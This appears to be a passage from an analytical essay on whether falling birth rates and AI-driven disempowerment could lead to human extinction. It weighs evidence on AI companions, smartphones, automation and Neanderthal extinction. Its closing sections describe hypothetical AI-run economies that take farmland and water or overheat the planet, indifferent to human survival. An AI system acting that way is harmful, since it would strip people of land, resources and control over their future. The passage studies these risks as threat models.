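The case that AI companions will reduce births is more speculative. Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, suggests in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* (Institute for Family Studies) that endlessly patient chatbots could draw young people away from dating just as AI damages their job prospects. He offers no data on companions and admits that the outcome is still uncertain.

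Smartphones are the closest comparison with data, and Digital Journal's *Killing the mood* (2026) reported on new American studies that identify them as a key cause of falling births. AT&T was the only American network to sell the iPhone from June 2007 to February 2011, so Myers and Hooper (2026) compared places with different AT&T coverage. They estimated that access to an iPhone cut births by 4.5% to 8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2% to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24. Teenagers plan few of their pregnancies, so phones may have prevented many births that the mothers didn't want at the time. Even if phones reduced births by keeping young people apart, AI companions may not have the same effect, since some people could use them to practise social skills or find a partner.

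AI could also make it easier to raise children, if it reduced the cost of care or gave parents more time. Research on working from home gives a rough idea of how much time matters. *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) found that American women aged 20 to 39 would plan an average of 0.15 more children if they became able to work from home. If they carried out those plans, fertility would rise from 1.6 to about 1.75 children per woman, still well below replacement. Robots that could safely look after a toddler might help more, but none are on sale. Better fertility treatment might help too, since Hotchkiss and Partey found that medical difficulty in having children has risen in every generation since the baby boomers.

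The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether AI will raise or lower births. If it resembles industrial robots, its overall effect will be small.

### Would fewer people make other dangers worse?

One argument is that population decline would reduce society's capacity to respond to every other danger, and so make each of them worse, long before extinction became a concern. A smaller population has fewer people to research pandemics or AI safety, and an older one spends more on pensions and health care, which leaves less money for emergencies.

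At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, so all future generations together would number only 2.5 times as many people as the present one. If discoveries depend on how many people are researching, those generations could only ever make a limited number of them.

Some of the figures used to support the argument are weaker than they seem. Japan, whose population has been shrinking since about 2008, is a common example. Japan Patent Office counts show that patent applications there fell by about a third between 2000 and 2020, not by 43% as is sometimes claimed, and some of that fall came before the population began to shrink. International applications by Japanese applicants rose about fivefold over the same period, so domestic filings are a poor measure of how inventive the country was.

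AI can probably maintain the supply of goods and discoveries by doing the work of the missing workers and researchers. *Low Total Fertility in Simple Economic Systems* (2024) briefly makes a similar argument, pointing to the productivity gains expected from new technology. But this doesn't protect people's influence, because a country that fills the gaps with AI comes to depend less on the workers it still has. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to begin this way.

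The step from fewer people to more automation has better evidence than most of the loop. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more robots. Matysiak and colleagues list South Korea, Singapore and China as the countries with the most industrial robots per worker, and all three have extremely low fertility. Perhaps they bought robots because they were running short of young workers, so the pattern may not be evidence that robots reduce births.

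To close the loop, automation would then have to reduce births, and the studies of robots suggest it does so only weakly. Falling numbers may therefore speed up disempowerment while being little affected by it.

### How long a decline in births would take

Low fertility would lead to extinction slowly. Suppose that replacement is 2.1 births per woman and a generation lasts 30 years. If fertility stayed at 1.5 births per woman, the population would shrink by a factor of 1.4 each generation and take about 40 generations, or 1,200 years, to fall from 8.2 billion to 10,000. The table gives the results for other constant levels of fertility.

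| Births per woman | Time for the population to halve | Time to fall from 8.2 billion to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 135 years | about 2,650 years |
| 1.5 | 62 years | about 1,200 years |
| 1.35 | 47 years | about 920 years |
| 1.0 | 28 years | about 550 years |

These times leave out the decades in which a population with many young people keeps growing. In *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which includes that delay, fertility falls to about 1.35 in the long run and world population reaches 10,000 around the year 3002, close to the figure in the table.

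The assumption that everyone will keep having few children for a thousand years is hard to believe. Hess notes that the Amish, a religious group that avoids much modern technology, have the highest fertility in the United States. Suppose one person in 10,000 belonged to groups that averaged three births per woman and retained all their children as members, while everyone else averaged 1.5. After about 400 years, the two populations would be equal, at roughly 94 million each, and the total would start to grow. In reality, some children leave such groups and the groups' fertility may fall, so this is not a forecast. But extinction through low fertility would require every group to have too few children, including those that have resisted the trend so far.

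Over the few decades in which people expect AI to transform society, low fertility would change the age of the population far more than its size. Any AI-driven extinction within that time would therefore have to come mostly from a rise in deaths.

### The Neanderthals and the smallest viable population

Small-population effects may have driven one kind of human, the Neanderthals, to extinction. Krist Vaesen and colleagues tested this in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019). They simulated initial populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals for up to 10,000 years, using data on modern hunter-gatherers to estimate births and deaths.

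Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. Allee effects could wipe out populations of up to 1,000 if so few Neanderthals found mates that no more than a quarter of the women gave birth in a given year. When the researchers combined inbreeding and Allee effects with random fluctuations in births, deaths and the sex ratio, populations of every size they tried could die out. Neanderthals might therefore have died out without modern humans killing or outcompeting them. This explanation remains unproven because nobody knows how often Neanderthal women gave birth.

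Today's human population is more than a million times larger than the largest in the simulations. Inbreeding and bad luck in individual births are negligible at that size, and people can find partners across a city or an ocean. Almost everyone would have to die before these effects mattered.

They could matter sooner if a collapse left survivors in groups that had no contact with one another. If a million survivors were scattered in 10,000 isolated groups of 100, each group would face the dangers Vaesen and colleagues modelled. But even if each had a 90% chance of dying out, about 1,000 would be expected to survive, unless the same cause killed them all. The survivors could later spread into the empty land.

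Estimates of the smallest viable human population differ because researchers ask different questions. In 2018, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that a spaceship crew starting with 98 people could sustain itself for a journey of thousands of years under strict control of who had children with whom. In 2014, Cameron Smith recommended at least 14,000 people, to leave a margin for disasters and maintain healthy genetic variety. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the timescale above, because at 1.5 births per woman, a fall from 10,000 people to 1,000 would add only about 200 years.

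### From disempowerment to extinction

Extinction would require something else to kill the people who survive disempowerment or collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat survival as a separate probability, which depends on the disaster and the period considered. For example, if someone estimates a 20% chance of permanent disempowerment this century, and a 10% chance that it would lead to extinction within a further century, the chance of extinction by that route is 2%.

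The most direct candidate for the missing mechanism is the most extreme form of absolute disempowerment. In Critch's production web, for example, the machines use up the drinking water and farmland. Ecologists would call this habitat loss, which doesn't depend on feedback from small population size.

Habitat loss could kill billions and still leave survivors. If an AI-run economy took 99% of the world's farmland, the rest would feed about 82 million people at today's yields and diets. For the remaining land to feed only 10,000, the economy would have to take all but about one part in 820,000, including plots farmed by hand on land that nobody else wants. Competition for land might not go that far, since the last plots would be worth little to an economy that already had the rest.

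A change to the whole planet would be more dangerous because it would leave no refuge. Waste heat could cause such a change. People use about 20 trillion watts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If an automated economy doubled its energy use every five years, then after 50 years its waste heat would equal about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight, enough to warm the surface by roughly 10°C. After another 15 years, it would exceed the absorbed sunlight, and the warming would reach about 70°C, which nobody could survive in the open.

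This calculation assumes that growth continues at an extraordinary pace, that nobody stops it, and that the energy comes from nuclear reactors or from space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Machines work badly in extreme heat, so AI systems might have their own reasons to limit the warming or move their industry into space. Even so, it is physically possible for people to lose their habitat this way without any system intending to kill them.

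Whoever controlled such an economy could keep people alive and give up very little, by leaving them 1% of the land and a tolerable climate. Whether disempowerment led to extinction would then depend on whether the AI systems, or the people directing them, cared at all about human survival. Bales suggested that even imperfect control over how AI develops might be enough to secure that minimal concern.

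The extinction vortex could still matter once few people were left. Like the heath hens on their island, people confined to one refuge would be in danger from a single disaster, such as an epidemic or a failed harvest, especially if they depended on machines they could no longer repair. Several distant communities that could each feed themselves would be much safer, but they would have little protection against a planet-wide change in climate or an AI that set out to find them.
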